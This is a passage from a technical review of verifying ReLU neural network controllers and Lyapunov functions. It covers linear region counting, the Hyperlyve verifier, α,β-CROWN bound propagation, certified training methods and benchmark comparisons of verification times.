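Solving a linear program at each layer removes this problem. If x lies between 0 and 1, the first unit of the tent is always on, and the constraints above keep the output of the second unit between max(0, x − ½) and x/2. These limits bound t(x) between 0 and 1, which is its exact range, so the same argument applies to the next layer. Only one unit per layer needs a binary variable.

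The remaining ten variables have 1,024 combinations, and each corresponds to one linear piece. If the verifier has to examine every piece separately, it has as many cases to check for the deep network as for the shallow one. With one hidden layer, a verifier that lists regions is even guaranteed to run in polynomial time. Depth helps more if the solver can check many pieces together. For example, solving the linear programs proves that the deep network's output never exceeds 1, without splitting any cases.

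A trained policy may not have such a convenient structure. *Depth-Width Trade-offs for ReLU Networks via Sharkovsky's Theorem* (2019) points out that slightly changing the weights of a network that applies the same function repeatedly can greatly change its behaviour. The tent map shows how large the advantage of depth can be, but we can't infer the advantage for a controller from it.

### Deep and shallow networks for predictive controllers

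Karg and Lucia prove that deep ReLU networks can represent any predictive controller for a linear system exactly, provided that its cost is quadratic and its constraints are linear. The proof has two steps:

1. For each control input, write the policy as the difference of two convex functions, each of which is the largest of finitely many affine functions.
2. Compute each maximum with a narrow network that considers one affine function per layer.

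The second step uses the identity max(a, b) = b + relu(a − b). In each layer, one unit updates the largest value so far, while the other n pass the state to the next layer. The width is therefore n + 1, and the depth is at most the number of affine functions.

In a small example with five regions, each convex function had three pieces, so Karg and Lucia used two networks with three hidden layers of 3 units. They trained the networks instead of constructing them and treated an error below 0.001 as exact.

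This construction needs one layer per affine function, so a controller with thousands of different pieces could need thousands of layers. Unlike the tent map, it does not dramatically reduce the number of units. The theorem guarantees that a deep network can match the policy exactly, but not that it can do so with few units.

Their simulations support depth more directly. They compared deep and shallow networks with similar memory use, each over 10,000 runs. The settling times in the table are relative to the exact controller.

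| System | Hidden layers × width | ReLU units | Memory (kB) | Settling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two masses | 6 × 6 | 36 | 1.93 | 1.015 |
| Two masses | 1 × 43 | 43 | 2.02 | 1.125 |
| Pendulum on a cart | 6 × 10 | 60 | 4.77 | 1.038 |
| Pendulum on a cart | 1 × 120 | 120 | 5.63 | 1.060 |

The deep networks performed better than the shallow ones and had fewer units. For the pendulum, a mixed-integer program would need at most half as many binary variables for the deep network as for the shallow one. However, their settling times differed by only about two percentage points.

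A shortage of linear regions probably does not explain the results. With four state variables, 43 units in one layer can create up to 136,698 regions, far more than the 2,317 that the exact controller for the two masses has. But the borders between a shallow network's regions run straight across the whole state space, so they may match the controller's regions poorly. Training may also have worked better for the deep networks.

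Karg and Lucia simulated the deep networks from many starting states to estimate how often the networks satisfy the limits. For an ellipsoidal set of starting states, they found with more than 99.9% confidence that the probability of satisfying the limits is at least 98.5% for the masses and 97.0% for the pendulum. They did not measure verification time or prove stability for these networks.

### What recent work adds on size

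*ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* derives a bound on sufficient network size for linear systems. The bound depends mostly on the product of width and depth, which also largely determines the number of units. Adding depth takes less computation than adding width, because the number of multiplications grows linearly with depth but with the square of the width. The bound gives little reason to prefer either one for limiting the number of yes-or-no variables.

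The bound also far exceeds the size needed in practice. For a double integrator, one of the sizes it permits is 2,223 layers with a width of 666,000, or about 10¹⁵ parameters, but a trained network with three hidden layers of 8 units each (177 parameters in total) was enough. Mixed-integer programming proved that this network's control inputs differ from those of the predictive controller by at most 0.0009, and that the closed loop converges to a set covering 1% of the certified region. *Data-driven learning of feedback maps for explicit robust predictive control* (2025) also reports that a trained network with a depth of only 6 achieved the required accuracy for a system with four state variables.

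The 177-parameter network's small error is probably due in part to its training, which minimised a smooth version of the largest error instead of the average error. That objective suits a proof that depends on the worst state. The double integrator in this study differs slightly from the one used by Schwan and colleagues, so the errors are not directly comparable. Still, the result suggests that a designer should try a better training objective before adding layers.

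Accuracy near the target can also improve without more units. For a system with 12 state variables, the same paper compares two networks with three hidden layers of 192 units, one of which has additional scaling of its inputs and outputs. The system came to rest about 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ from the target with the scaled network, compared with 9 × 10⁻⁴ with the ordinary one, but the scaled network had larger errors far from the target. The experiments use only one architecture for each system, so they do not show whether depth makes verification faster.

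### Nonlinear predictive controllers

The exact encoding of the controller relies on linear dynamics. For a nonlinear system, the planning problem is generally not convex, and suboptimal plans may also satisfy the optimality conditions. Recent papers on nonlinear controllers therefore use other methods, in which the number of ReLU units matters less directly.

*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) also treats the network's error as a disturbance that a robust controller must tolerate, and bounds it using Lipschitz constants and the spacing of the training data. If every state is within a distance d of a training state, the error can exceed the error at the nearest training state by at most d times the sum of the two policies' Lipschitz constants. This bound requires no binary variables, but with n state variables,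 halving d on a regular grid takes about 2ⁿ times as many samples. A network with a larger Lipschitz constant also needs denser data, regardless of its size.

In *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Margellos and Cannon (2026) instead bound how far the cost of the network's plan exceeds the minimum. If the excess is small enough at every state in a suitable set, the system converges to a neighbourhood of the target. They use branch and bound to divide the starting states and the predicted states and inputs into smaller sets, on which they replace the nonlinear dynamics with convex constraints. However, they estimate the cost of the network's plan from samples, so they can show only with high confidence that the bound holds for a large proportion of states. As they acknowledge, this does not by itself prove stability, because the proof requires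 the bound to hold at every state.

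## Counting the linear regions of trained networks

Architecture and input dimension limit how many linear regions a network can have, but the actual number depends on its weights. Hyperlyve, the verifier by Yarbrough and colleagues, lists every region of a ReLU Lyapunov function inside a chosen box and checks the Lyapunov conditions on each one. Its region counts help test whether the number of units predicts how much computation a proof needs.

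Wayment, Yarbrough and colleagues published a first version in May 2026. It handled only one hidden layer and could only check a finished network. The November 2026 version handles several hidden layers and also trains the network.

### Finding the regions

Hyperlyve identifies a region by its pattern of on and off units. Two neighbouring regions with different patterns can have the same affine function, but *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) shows that this is uncommon, so the number of patterns is usually close to the number of linear regions.

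For the first hidden layer, the search works as follows:

1. Choose a state in the box and record which units are on there.
2. Find the facets of its region, which are the flat pieces of the region's boundary. Each facet lies on the edge of the box or on a hyperplane where at least one unit switches.
3. Cross a facet by flipping the units that switch there. If the resulting pattern is new, use a small linear program to find the largest ball that fits inside the new region. Discard the region if the ball's radius is practically zero.
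4. Repeat this for every new region until no facet leads to an unvisited one.

The search finds every region because the regions fill the box without gaps.

Several units can switch between active and inactive at the same facet. For example, when V = |x₁| + |x₂| is written with four ReLU units, relu(x₁) and relu(−x₁) both switch at x₁ = 0. The program in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022) also moves from region to region, but Yarbrough and colleagues report that it gives incorrect results for Lyapunov functions in which many hyperplanes meet at the target.

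Second-layer units switch along hyperplanes within each first-layer region, so Hyperlyve treats each region as a new bounded set and runs the same search inside it. It repeats this for each further layer. Regions inside different parent regions cannot overlap, so these searches can run in parallel without a shared list of visited regions.

Most units do not switch at the boundary of a given region. Gaines and Bi (2026) prove in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* that regions have at most 2n facets on average for n inputs, whatever the network's width and depth. With two inputs, for example, the average region has at most four sides. Their code still solves a linear program for every unit in every region, whereas Hyperlyve uses a convex-hull algorithm to compute all of a region's facets and corners at once. The convex-hull algorithm is efficient in low dimensions, but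 Yarbrough and colleagues expect linear programs to become the better choice as the dimension grows.

### Checking each region

As in the earlier eight-unit example, Hyperlyve only checks that V is positive at the corners of each region. The target must be a corner, because V is affine on each region and cannot have a strict minimum anywhere else. To ensure this, Hyperlyve keeps the first layer's biases at zero during training, so all first-layer hyperplanes pass through the target. It also adjusts the output bias after each training round to make V(0) = 0.

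For the decrease condition, V has a constant gradient c on each region, so it changes at the rate c · f(x), where f now describes the whole closed loop. The verifier therefore only has to bound f. Hyperlyve encloses the region in a box and computes a linear upper bound there. If this is inconclusive, it uses linear programs to account for the region's actual shape, then splits the box if necessary. It excludes states within 10⁻⁶ of the target in every coordinate.

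The first version instead searched each region for the worst state by sampling and local optimisation. This search could miss a counterexample, so its guarantee held only in the limit of infinitely dense sampling. The bounds in the new version remove this weakness.

One of the test systems is simple enough to check by hand:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₂.

The system is stable but has no polynomial Lyapunov function that works for all states. Take the candidate V = |x₁| + |x₂| on the square from −10 to 10. V has four linear regions, one for each quadrant. It falls throughout the two lower quadrants. In the upper right quadrant, the gradient of V is (1, 1), so V changes at the rate x₁x₂ − x₁ − x₂. This rate is 3 at (3, 3), so that point is a counterexample. The upper left quadrant fails in the same way.

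The function V = |x₁| + 10|x₂| passes. In the upper-right quadrant, its rate of change is x₁(x₂ − 1) − 10x₂. If x₂ is greater than 1, the first term is at most 10x₂ − 10, so the rate is at most −10. If x₂ is at most 1, neither term is positive, and both are zero only at the target. The same argument holds in the upper-left quadrant by symmetry, and V still falls in the lower quadrants. Four units and four regions are therefore enough. The network that Hyperlyve trained for this square had two hidden layers of 8 units and 73 regions.

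This example also shows a gap in Yarbrough and colleagues' claim that Hyperlyve certifies stability throughout the box. At (9, 9), x₁ grows at a rate of 72, so the state soon leaves the box. It eventually returns because the system is stable from every starting state, but the certificate guarantees convergence only from the sublevel set |x₁| + 10|x₂| ≤ 10, which covers 5% of the box.

### Why the check is hard in general

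If either Lyapunov condition fails, a single state that violates it is a short proof of the failure. Problems whose "no" answers have short proofs form the class co-NP. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking positivity is co-NP-complete, so it is among the hardest problems in this class and has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. Checking positivity takes only polynomial time if the corners of all the regions are already known, so the hard part is finding the corners.

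It is hard to decide whether a network's output is ever positive, even with a single hidden layer. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves this by reduction from a graph problem. Given a graph whose edges have positive or negative weights, the problem is to decide whether the nodes can be split into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight. Such a split exists exactly when the sum of wᵢⱼ|xᵢ − xⱼ| over all edges is positive for some x, where wᵢⱼ is the weight of the edge between nodes i and j.

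The decrease condition is also co-NP-complete, but the difficulty can come from the dynamics alone. The proof by Yarbrough and colleagues uses a 1987 result by Katta Murty and Santosh Kabadi, which shows that it is NP-complete to decide whether a quadratic function is at least zero anywhere on a polytope. If V has gradient (1, …, 1) on the polytope and the components of f add up to the quadratic function, that function is V's rate of change. The problem is therefore hard even within one region, and a smaller Lyapunov network would not make it easier. (The co-NP part of the result assumes that a computer can check a counterexample in polynomial time, which may not hold for every nonlinear system.)

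Counting a network's linear regions exactly is hard if the input dimension can grow. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that it is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem. They also find six definitions of a linear region in the literature, so counts from different papers may not be comparable.

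### Region counts in eight networks

Yarbrough and colleagues timed how long Hyperlyve took to list the regions of networks from verification benchmarks and from their own experiments. The table also gives the maximum number of regions possible with the same number of units in one hidden layer.

| Network | Inputs | Hidden layers × width | Units | Regions | One-layer maximum | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
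| Database index | 1 | 5 × 128 | 640 | 236 | 641 | 4.6 |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 2 | 7 layers of 8 to 256 | 1,064 | 280,217 | 566,581 | 77.6 |
| Lorenz Lyapunov function | 3 | 2 × 24 | 48 | 8,222 | 18,473 | 4.8 |
| Stanford Bunny (3D shape) | 3 | 3 × 16 | 48 | 31,168 | 18,473 | 5.2 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 6 × 50 | 300 | 39,835 | 20 billion | 8.0 |
| Epidemic Lyapunov function | 6 | 3 × 8 | 24 | 284 | 190,051 | 4.6 |
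| Lunar lander policy | 8 | 2 × 64 | 128 | 734 | 1.5 trillion | 4.6 |
| Rejoin (aerospace policy) | 8 | 2 × 256 | 512 | 6,370,164 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 940.2 |

The number of units is a poor predictor of the number of regions. The database index has 640 units but only 236 regions, because it has a single input. The number of inputs does not fully predict it either. The Rejoin network has as many inputs as the lunar lander policy and four times as many units, but about 8,700 times as many regions. The Lorenz and Bunny networks have the same number of units and inputs, yet their region counts differ by a factor of almost four.

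Part of the variation may come from the choice of box, the bounded set of inputs within which regions are counted. Yarbrough and colleagues do not give the sizes of these boxes. The lunar lander policy could have many more regions outside its box, but a proof over the same box needs only the regions inside it.

The time to list the regions depends much more closely on how many there are. The three networks with the fewest regions all took 4.6 seconds, which suggests a fixed startup time of about that length. Beyond that, the three networks with the most regions took roughly 0.1 to 0.3 milliseconds per region, despite different shapes and input dimensions.

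Hyperlyve's advertised speedup of more than 150 times comes from the ACAS Xu network, on which Gaines and Bi's program took 1,212 seconds. The RPM program took 350 seconds on the same network, and was slightly faster than Hyperlyve on the database index and the lunar lander policy. Neither RPM nor Gaines and Bi's program finished TaxiNet or Rejoin within an hour.

The single-layer version of Hyperlyve shows similar variation. In four dimensions, a 50-unit network had 14,474 regions in its box, about 6% of the maximum, while an 80-unit network had 876,655, or 53% of the maximum. Checking the 80-unit network took 1,519 seconds.

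### Why depth adds few regions in practice

Hanin and Rolnick prove a bound on the average number of regions in networks with random weights. For N units and n inputs, with N at least n, the average number per unit of volume in a sufficiently large cube is at most

(TN)ⁿ/n!.

The constant T depends on how steeply the units' inputs change with the network's input and on how tightly the biases cluster. If both stay bounded, the bound does not depend on depth. For comparison, the maximum number of regions for one hidden layer is about Nⁿ/n! when N is much larger than n.

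The case of one input explains why. A unit in a deep layer creates a border each time its input crosses the threshold where the unit switches. To create many borders, the unit's input must rise and fall past that threshold many times, which requires steep slopes or precise coordination between weights and biases. The composed tent maps from the previous section have both. After ten layers, the function's slope is 1,024 in magnitude, and in every layer one unit switches exactly halfway up the previous zigzag. Random weights are unlikely to produce this pattern. *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs* (Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner, 2025) proves that, for very wide random networks with one input, the expected number of regions is approximately the total number of units, regardless of depth.

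Training could make the slopes steeper and invalidate the bound, so Hanin and Rolnick also counted regions during training. They trained one network, with three hidden layers of 32 units, to memorise random labels for points in a plane, a task for which more regions should help. It started with about 96²/2 = 4,608 regions. The number rose as the network memorised more points, but only by a small constant factor.

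Gaines and Bi tested depth more directly. They trained networks to separate three clusters of points and counted every region in the input space. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Hidden layers × width | Units | 2 inputs | 3 inputs | 4 inputs | 5 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 16 | 16 | 137 | 697 | 2,517 | 6,885 |
| 2 × 8 | 16 | 135 | 710 | 2,245 | 5,803 |
| 4 × 4 | 16 | 88 | 291 | 448 | 1,207 |
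| 2 × 16 | 32 | 541 | 5,628 | 42,243 | 269,000 |
| 4 × 8 | 32 | 497 | 4,073 | 35,767 | 182,000 |

With 16 units in total, a two-layer network has about as many regions as a one-layer network. A four-layer network has far fewer, probably because the four units in its first layer can create at most 16 regions and pass only four numbers to the next layer. Counts for the deeper networks vary considerably between runs, and the task is simple. Depth can still add some regions, since the Bunny network has 1.7 times as many as a single layer of 48 units could produce.

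Networks trained for control follow a similar pattern. In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) trained policies on four simulated movement tasks, using 18 architectures with 32 to 192 units in one to four hidden layers. Along the paths that the trained policies followed, the number of region changes per unit of distance was roughly proportional to the number of units and slightly higher in deeper networks. On the running task they examine in detail, this density rose by about 50% during training, and value networks behaved similarly. However, a path is one-dimensional, so these results do not show how many regions a verifier would find in a full box of states.

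These results suggest that a verifier that lists regions usually needs much less computation to check a trained deep network than the worst-case bounds imply. They do not show that the deep network needs less computation to check than a shallow network that controls equally well, because none of the experiments matched networks by closed-loop performance.

### Training with counterexamples

The new Hyperlyve alternates between training a Lyapunov function and verifying it. The loss at the sampled states has three parts:

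V(0)² + mean of φ(−V(x)) + 1.5 × mean of φ(∇V(x)ᵀf(x)),

where φ(z) = log(1 + e⁸ᶻ)/8 is a smooth version of relu(z). The second part penalises values of V that are negative or barely positive, and the third penalises states where V rises or barely falls.

After each round, the verifier checks every region and returns a counterexample from each one that fails. For the decrease condition, a local search then moves the counterexample towards the worst violation nearby. Training continues on all counterexamples found so far and a new sample of states until no region fails.

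Checking every region gives the next round more information than stopping at the first failure. In an early round for the Lorenz system, the verifiers Hyperlyve, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each found a counterexample in about two seconds. Hyperlyve then found another 220 in about nine seconds.

### The stability comparison

Yarbrough and colleagues compared the full training and verification process with three other tools. Fossil trains networks with squared activation functions and uses dReal to verify them. LyZNet, by Liu and colleagues, also uses dReal. The third tool, from *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025), estimates the region of attraction and then uses α,β-CROWN.

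The pendulum and the two-link robot arm had fixed neural controllers with tanh units, because Hyperlyve does not train controllers. The Lorenz system's parameters made it stable without control. In the epidemic model, each state variable is the level of infection at one node of a network, and the target is zero infection at every node.

The table gives the hidden-layer widths and the total time in seconds, with a limit of one hour.

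| System (state variables) | Fossil | LyZNet | Two-stage method | Hyperlyve | Hyperlyve regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (2) | 5: 703 | 30, 30: 318 | 40, 40: 595 | 8, 8: 11 | 37 |
| Lorenz (3) | 10: timeout | 16, 16: 251 | 64, 64: 425 | 24, 24: 43 | 10,868 |
| Two-link arm (4) | 10: timeout | timeout | 64, 64: error | 14, 14, 14: 3,194 | 3,010 |
| Epidemic (3) | 10: 2.6 | 10, 10: 150 | not run | 8, 8, 8: 7.0 | 85 |
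| Epidemic (4) | 10: 3.1 | 10, 10: timeout | not run | 8, 8, 8: 6.3 | 167 |
| Epidemic (5) | 10: 112 | not run | not run | 8, 8, 8: 10.3 | 46 |
| Epidemic (10) | 10: timeout | not run | not run | 8, 8, 8: 77 | 107 |

Hyperlyve was the only tool to certify the arm and the ten-dimensional epidemic model, although Fossil was faster on the smallest epidemic models. The network for the ten-dimensional model has only 107 regions, partly because the epidemic variables range from 0 to 1. This puts the target at a corner of the box these ranges form, and many of the regions that meet there lie outside the box.

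These results do not isolate the effect of network size. Yarbrough and colleagues chose each tool's network sizes to match those used for the most similar system in that tool's original paper, and the activation functions and training methods also differ. The times are averages over successful runs only. Fossil and Hyperlyve check a given box, whereas LyZNet and the two-stage method find and certify a region of attraction. A box on which V decreases may be larger than that region without guaranteeing convergence from more starting states. The tools also exclude areas of different sizes around the target, from a radius of about 10⁻⁶ for Hyperlyve to 0.01 for LyZNet and roughly 0.1, after rescaling, for the two-stage method.

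A fairer comparison gives the same finished Lyapunov function to several verifiers. The times below are for verification alone, in seconds.

| System (state variables) | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (2) | 14.7 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Lorenz (3) | 32.7 | 8.4 | 11.7 |
| Two-link arm (4) | timeout | timeout | 143.2 |
| Epidemic (10) | timeout | timeout | about 3 |

Hyperlyve ran on a 64-core processor, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck had a powerful graphics processor. Vibecheck was faster on the Lorenz system, but neither competitor finished the arm or the largest epidemic model.

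The final check of the arm took less than 5% of the full run's 3,194 seconds. Most of the time went to training and to checking earlier candidates. Each of these checks could take about two minutes if Hyperlyve examined every region.

The arm also shows that the number of regions does not determine verification time. Its Lyapunov function had fewer than a third as many regions as the Lorenz system's, but each region took more than 40 times as long to check. The arm's closed loop contains sines, cosines, a matrix inverse and a controller with four hidden layers of 64 units, and the verifier must bound all of these in every region. The Lorenz equations contain only products and sums. Making the Lyapunov network smaller reduces the number of regions, but the time needed to check each one still depends on the controller and the dynamics.

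Dividing the box into regions can also help find rare errors. One of the last rejected candidates for the arm violated the conditions in only one region. Hyperlyve found a counterexample in 13 seconds, while α,β-CROWN took 3,160 seconds and Vibecheck timed out.

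## Making a network of given size easier to verify

The time a proof takes depends on a network's weights as well as its number of units, so a designer can make a network easier to verify without making it smaller. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a controller for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. The verifier α,β-CROWN took 1.1 hours on an earlier neural controller, but 144 seconds on one of the same size trained with their new method, which also had a certified region 16 times as large.

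### How bound propagation loses precision

Suppose that a policy for states between −1 and 1 has two units:

F(x) = relu(x) − relu(x − 0.5).

The control input is zero for negative x, rises to 0.5 and then stays there. The verifier has to prove that the input never exceeds 0.6.

CROWN, the bound propagation method behind α,β-CROWN, replaces each ReLU unit that can switch with an upper line and a lower line. An upper bound on F needs the upper line of the first unit, which is (x + 1)/2. The second unit has a minus sign, so the bound needs its lower line, which is α(x − 0.5) for any α from 0 to 1. This gives

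F(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − α(x − 0.5).

The largest value of the right-hand side is 1 for α = 0 and 1.5 for α = 1. The best choice is α = 0.5, which gives 0.75 at every x. This is still above 0.6, so the verifier cannot yet prove the property, although it is true.

Splitting the box at x = 0 solves the problem. On the left half, both units are off and F is zero. On the right half, the first unit is always on and needs no lines. With α = 1 for the second unit, the bound is x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5, which is the true maximum.

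Larger weights make the bound looser. The policy relu(4x) − relu(4x − 0.5) has the same maximum of 0.5 but reaches it sooner, and the best bound on the whole box rises from 0.75 to 2.25. This policy is the first one with x replaced by 4x, so a box around the kink at 0 must be four times narrower to give the same bound. If that were necessary in every direction, a system with six state variables would need 4,096 times as many boxes. (The large output weights in ELM-PI cause a similar problem for dReal.)

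The slack also carries into later layers. Suppose a unit in the next layer computes relu(F(x) − 0.6). It is always off because F never exceeds 0.5. But a bound of 0.75 on F allows the unit's input to be as high as 0.15, so the verifier has to replace this unit with two lines as well, which adds more slack.

### What α,β-CROWN adds

The α in α,β-CROWN refers to the slopes of the lower lines. Ladner and colleagues describe how the verifier improves these slopes by gradient ascent, for the bounds on both the output and the hidden layers. The β refers to a method that tightens the bounds after a split on a unit by including the constraint that the unit is on or off.

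For controllers, the verifier usually splits the box of states rather than the units, because there are only a few state variables. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) also changed the splitting rule to favour cuts through the target, where V hardly decreases and the bounds must be tightest. All the boxes need the same calculations, which suits a graphics processor.

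Yang and colleagues tested this verifier on networks that another team had verified with mixed-integer programming. It took 129 seconds instead of 448 for a cart-pole, and 217 instead of 1,935 for a model of an aircraft that takes off vertically. For a pendulum it was slower, at 11.3 seconds instead of 7.8, mostly because of its startup time. (The aircraft test covered a smaller set of states than intended because of an error in the other team's code, which Yang and colleagues reproduced to keep the comparison fair.)

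The verifier has since become faster on networks of the same kind. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025), the verifier's developers report a new method that discards parts of a box and tightens the bounds on hidden layers. They say it can reduce both the problem size and the running time by more than half for neural Lyapunov functions.

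In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN came first overall among 13 tools, followed by Vibecheck and PyRAT. The ranking covers image classifiers and many other networks, so it is only a rough guide for choosing a controller verifier. The competition also introduced a specification format that can describe properties involving several networks and nonlinear operations, both of which are common in stability proofs.

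### Training a policy and a Lyapunov function together

Yang and colleagues train the policy and V together, for systems that move in discrete steps. The conditions only have to hold where V(x) < c. From each of these states, V must fall by at least a fixed fraction in the next step, and the next state must stay in the box.

When they required V to decrease throughout the quadrotor's box instead, they could always find counterexamples during training.

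They make V positive by construction. One version is

V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(0)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)x‖₁,

where φ is a network, R is a matrix that training adjusts, ε is a small positive number and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. The second term is positive everywhere except at the target. The other version is a quadratic function, which is less expressive but often easier to train.

During training, a gradient-based search looks for states that violate the conditions and adds them to the training data. This takes much less computation than running a verifier in every round. Formal verification happens only at the end, although finding the largest possible c can require several runs.

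For a pendulum and a path-following vehicle, the policy had four hidden layers of 8 units and V had three hidden layers of 16, 16 and 8 units. Verification took 33 and 39 seconds, respectively. The quadrotor's policy had two hidden layers of 8 units and V was quadratic, but verification took 1.1 hours. The quadrotor has six state variables instead of two, which evidently mattered more than having fewer units.

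In two further systems, the controller had no direct access to the full state, so a second network, the observer, estimated it from the available measurements. The observer had two hidden layers of 8 units. The proof must cover the estimation errors as well as the state, which doubles the number of variables. A pendulum with only an angle sensor took 94 seconds, and a quadrotor with a simulated laser distance sensor took 8.9 hours.

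### Smaller weights, pruned units and fixed units

Yang and colleagues also penalize the sum of the absolute values of the weights, expecting this to make the networks less steep and therefore easier to verify. They report no run without the penalty, so its effect on verification time is unknown. A strong penalty can prevent the policy from reacting sharply where it needs to, as the change from relu(4x) to relu(x) in the example shows.

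A penalty of this kind pushes unimportant weights towards zero, after which a designer can prune the network by removing some units entirely. In the two-unit example, pruning the second unit leaves relu(x), and the bound becomes exact without any splitting. But the maximum is now 1, so the property that F never exceeds 0.6 is false. Because pruning can change the controller's outputs in this way, the pruned controller needs its own proof.

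Another option is to keep every unit but train the network so that fewer of them switch within the box. This tightens the bounds from bound propagation and leaves fewer binary variables in a mixed-integer program. The network again loses flexibility, because a unit that never switches contributes only an affine function. If no unit switches, the whole policy is affine on the box, and a linear controller could do the same job.

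### Training on the verifier's bounds

Shi and colleagues train directly on the quantity the verifier computes. Their method, CT-BaB, divides the box of states into smaller boxes and uses bound propagation to find an upper bound on the violation in each. Training then reduces these bounds by gradient descent, which is possible because every step of the calculation is differentiable.

In the two-unit example, the policy relu(kx) − relu(kx − 0.5) with k ≥ 1 has a true maximum of 0.5 for every k, so training on counterexamples to the limit of 0.6 would leave k unchanged. But the best bound on the whole box is k/2 + 0.25, so training on the bound would reduce k.

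A single bound for the whole box of states would be far too loose, so the method splits boxes during training wherever the bound still allows a violation. The quadrotor's training set grew from 46,336 boxes to 29 million. At the end, 95.6% of them passed without further splitting, and α,β-CROWN completed the proof. The verifier can start from either the whole box or the small boxes left from training.

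The next table compares the results with those of Yang and colleagues. The region sizes are volumes in the units of each system's state variables, so they can be compared only within a row.

| System (variables in the proof) | Yang: time | Yang: region | CT-BaB: time from the whole box | CT-BaB: time from the training boxes | CT-BaB: region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (2) | 33 s | 239 | 12.4 s | 1.8 s | 505 |
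| Path following (2) | 39 s | 18.3 | 19.2 s | 3.0 s | 20.8 |
| Pendulum, angle sensor (4) | 94 s | 6.26 | 48.8 s | 5.3 s | 12.2 |
| Quadrotor (6) | 1.1 h | 3.29 | 144 s | 49 s | 54.4 |
| Quadrotor, distance sensor (8) | 8.9 h | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | over 12 h | 0.8 h | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The times from the whole box are the best evidence that the weights themselves are easier to verify, because the verifier gets no help from training. The verifier finished faster and certified a larger region in four of the five systems. It timed out on the fifth, the quadrotor with a distance sensor, but the region it had to certify was 164 times as large as the earlier one.

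The comparison is not perfectly controlled. Shi and colleagues took the architectures from Yang and colleagues' code, which they say differs slightly from the published description. The earlier times come from the original paper, so hardware or changes to the verifier may account for part of the difference.

Training usually takes longer with the new method. For the quadrotor, it took 1.5 hours instead of 8 minutes, so training and verification together took 1.51 hours, compared with 1.24 hours with the earlier method. For the quadrotor with a distance sensor, the new method reduced the total from 9 hours to 2.8, though α,β-CROWN still had to examine 2.7 billion boxes.

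### Larger regions for continuous-time systems

*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* focuses on enlarging the region of attraction. The first stage trains on states from both inside and outside the current estimate of the region, and expands the box whenever simulated trajectories leave it but still converge. The second stage searches for counterexamples and removes them through further training.

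In a cart-pole experiment, all the sampled trajectories converged to the target after the first stage alone, but none of the trained networks passed formal verification. After both stages, networks with the same architecture passed in every run.

This study considers continuous-time systems, where the decrease condition multiplies the gradient of V by the dynamics. Linear bounds on products are often loose, so the study develops tighter bounds for the derivatives of tanh and similar functions. The verifier also adjusts the limits of the certified region when it finds a counterexample near them. Boxes it has already verified remain valid, so it does not have to start again.

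For six two-variable problems, α,β-CROWN took between 3 and 4 seconds, while dReal took from 114 seconds to almost 11 hours. The cart-pole, with four variables, took α,β-CROWN about 21 hours, and its certified region had a volume of 306. Shi and colleagues verified a cart-pole in 68 seconds, but their region had a volume of 1.35. They also used a quadratic V and discrete time steps, so the larger region explains only part of the difference in time.

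The study's largest regions have no formal proof. For the six-variable quadrotor, 58 hours of computation proved only that trajectories starting in the set V ≤ 0.2 never leave it. A search for counterexamples in the full region found none. For a 12-variable quadrotor, the evidence is that more than a million sampled trajectories converged.

### Limiting how steep V can be

Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, limit the steepness of V through its architecture. For any weights, their network satisfies

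|V(x) − V(y)| ≤ γ_V ‖x − y‖

for all states x and y. The designer chooses the constant γ_V before training.

This limit gives a simple lower bound on V over any box. If the centre of the box is m and its corners are a distance r away, V is at least V(m) − γ_V r throughout the box. The architecture also limits the second and third derivatives of V, which gives tighter bounds on small boxes. Wei and colleagues use these limits in their own branch-and-bound verifier, which runs on a graphics processor.

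The largest system tested was a robot arm with eight state variables. V had one hidden layer of 128 tanh units, and the policy had one of 32 ReLU units. Checking the decrease condition took an average of 5.12 hours with γ_V = 0.5 and 9.53 hours with γ_V = 1, with four training runs at each setting. For a quadrotor, raising γ_V from 0.5 to 1 increased the time from 293 to 506 seconds. For a pendulum, it made practically no difference, since every check took less than a second.

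Part of this speedup may be misleading. If V is a Lyapunov function, so is V/2, which proves the same thing but is half as steep. The verifier stops when the gap between its upper and lower bounds is below a fixed tolerance, and this tolerance is twice as large relative to V/2. Wei and colleagues warn that the apparent speedup from a much smaller γ_V is only a loss of relative precision. Some of the gain could still be real, because halving γ_V divides their limit on the second derivative by 2.8 but only halves the greatest possible height of V.

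The architecture makes the network less expressive. A very small γ_V also flattens V so much that it becomes harder to train. The proof for the arm excludes a ball of radius 0.24 around the target, partly because the method allows for disturbances that can keep the arm from settling exactly there.

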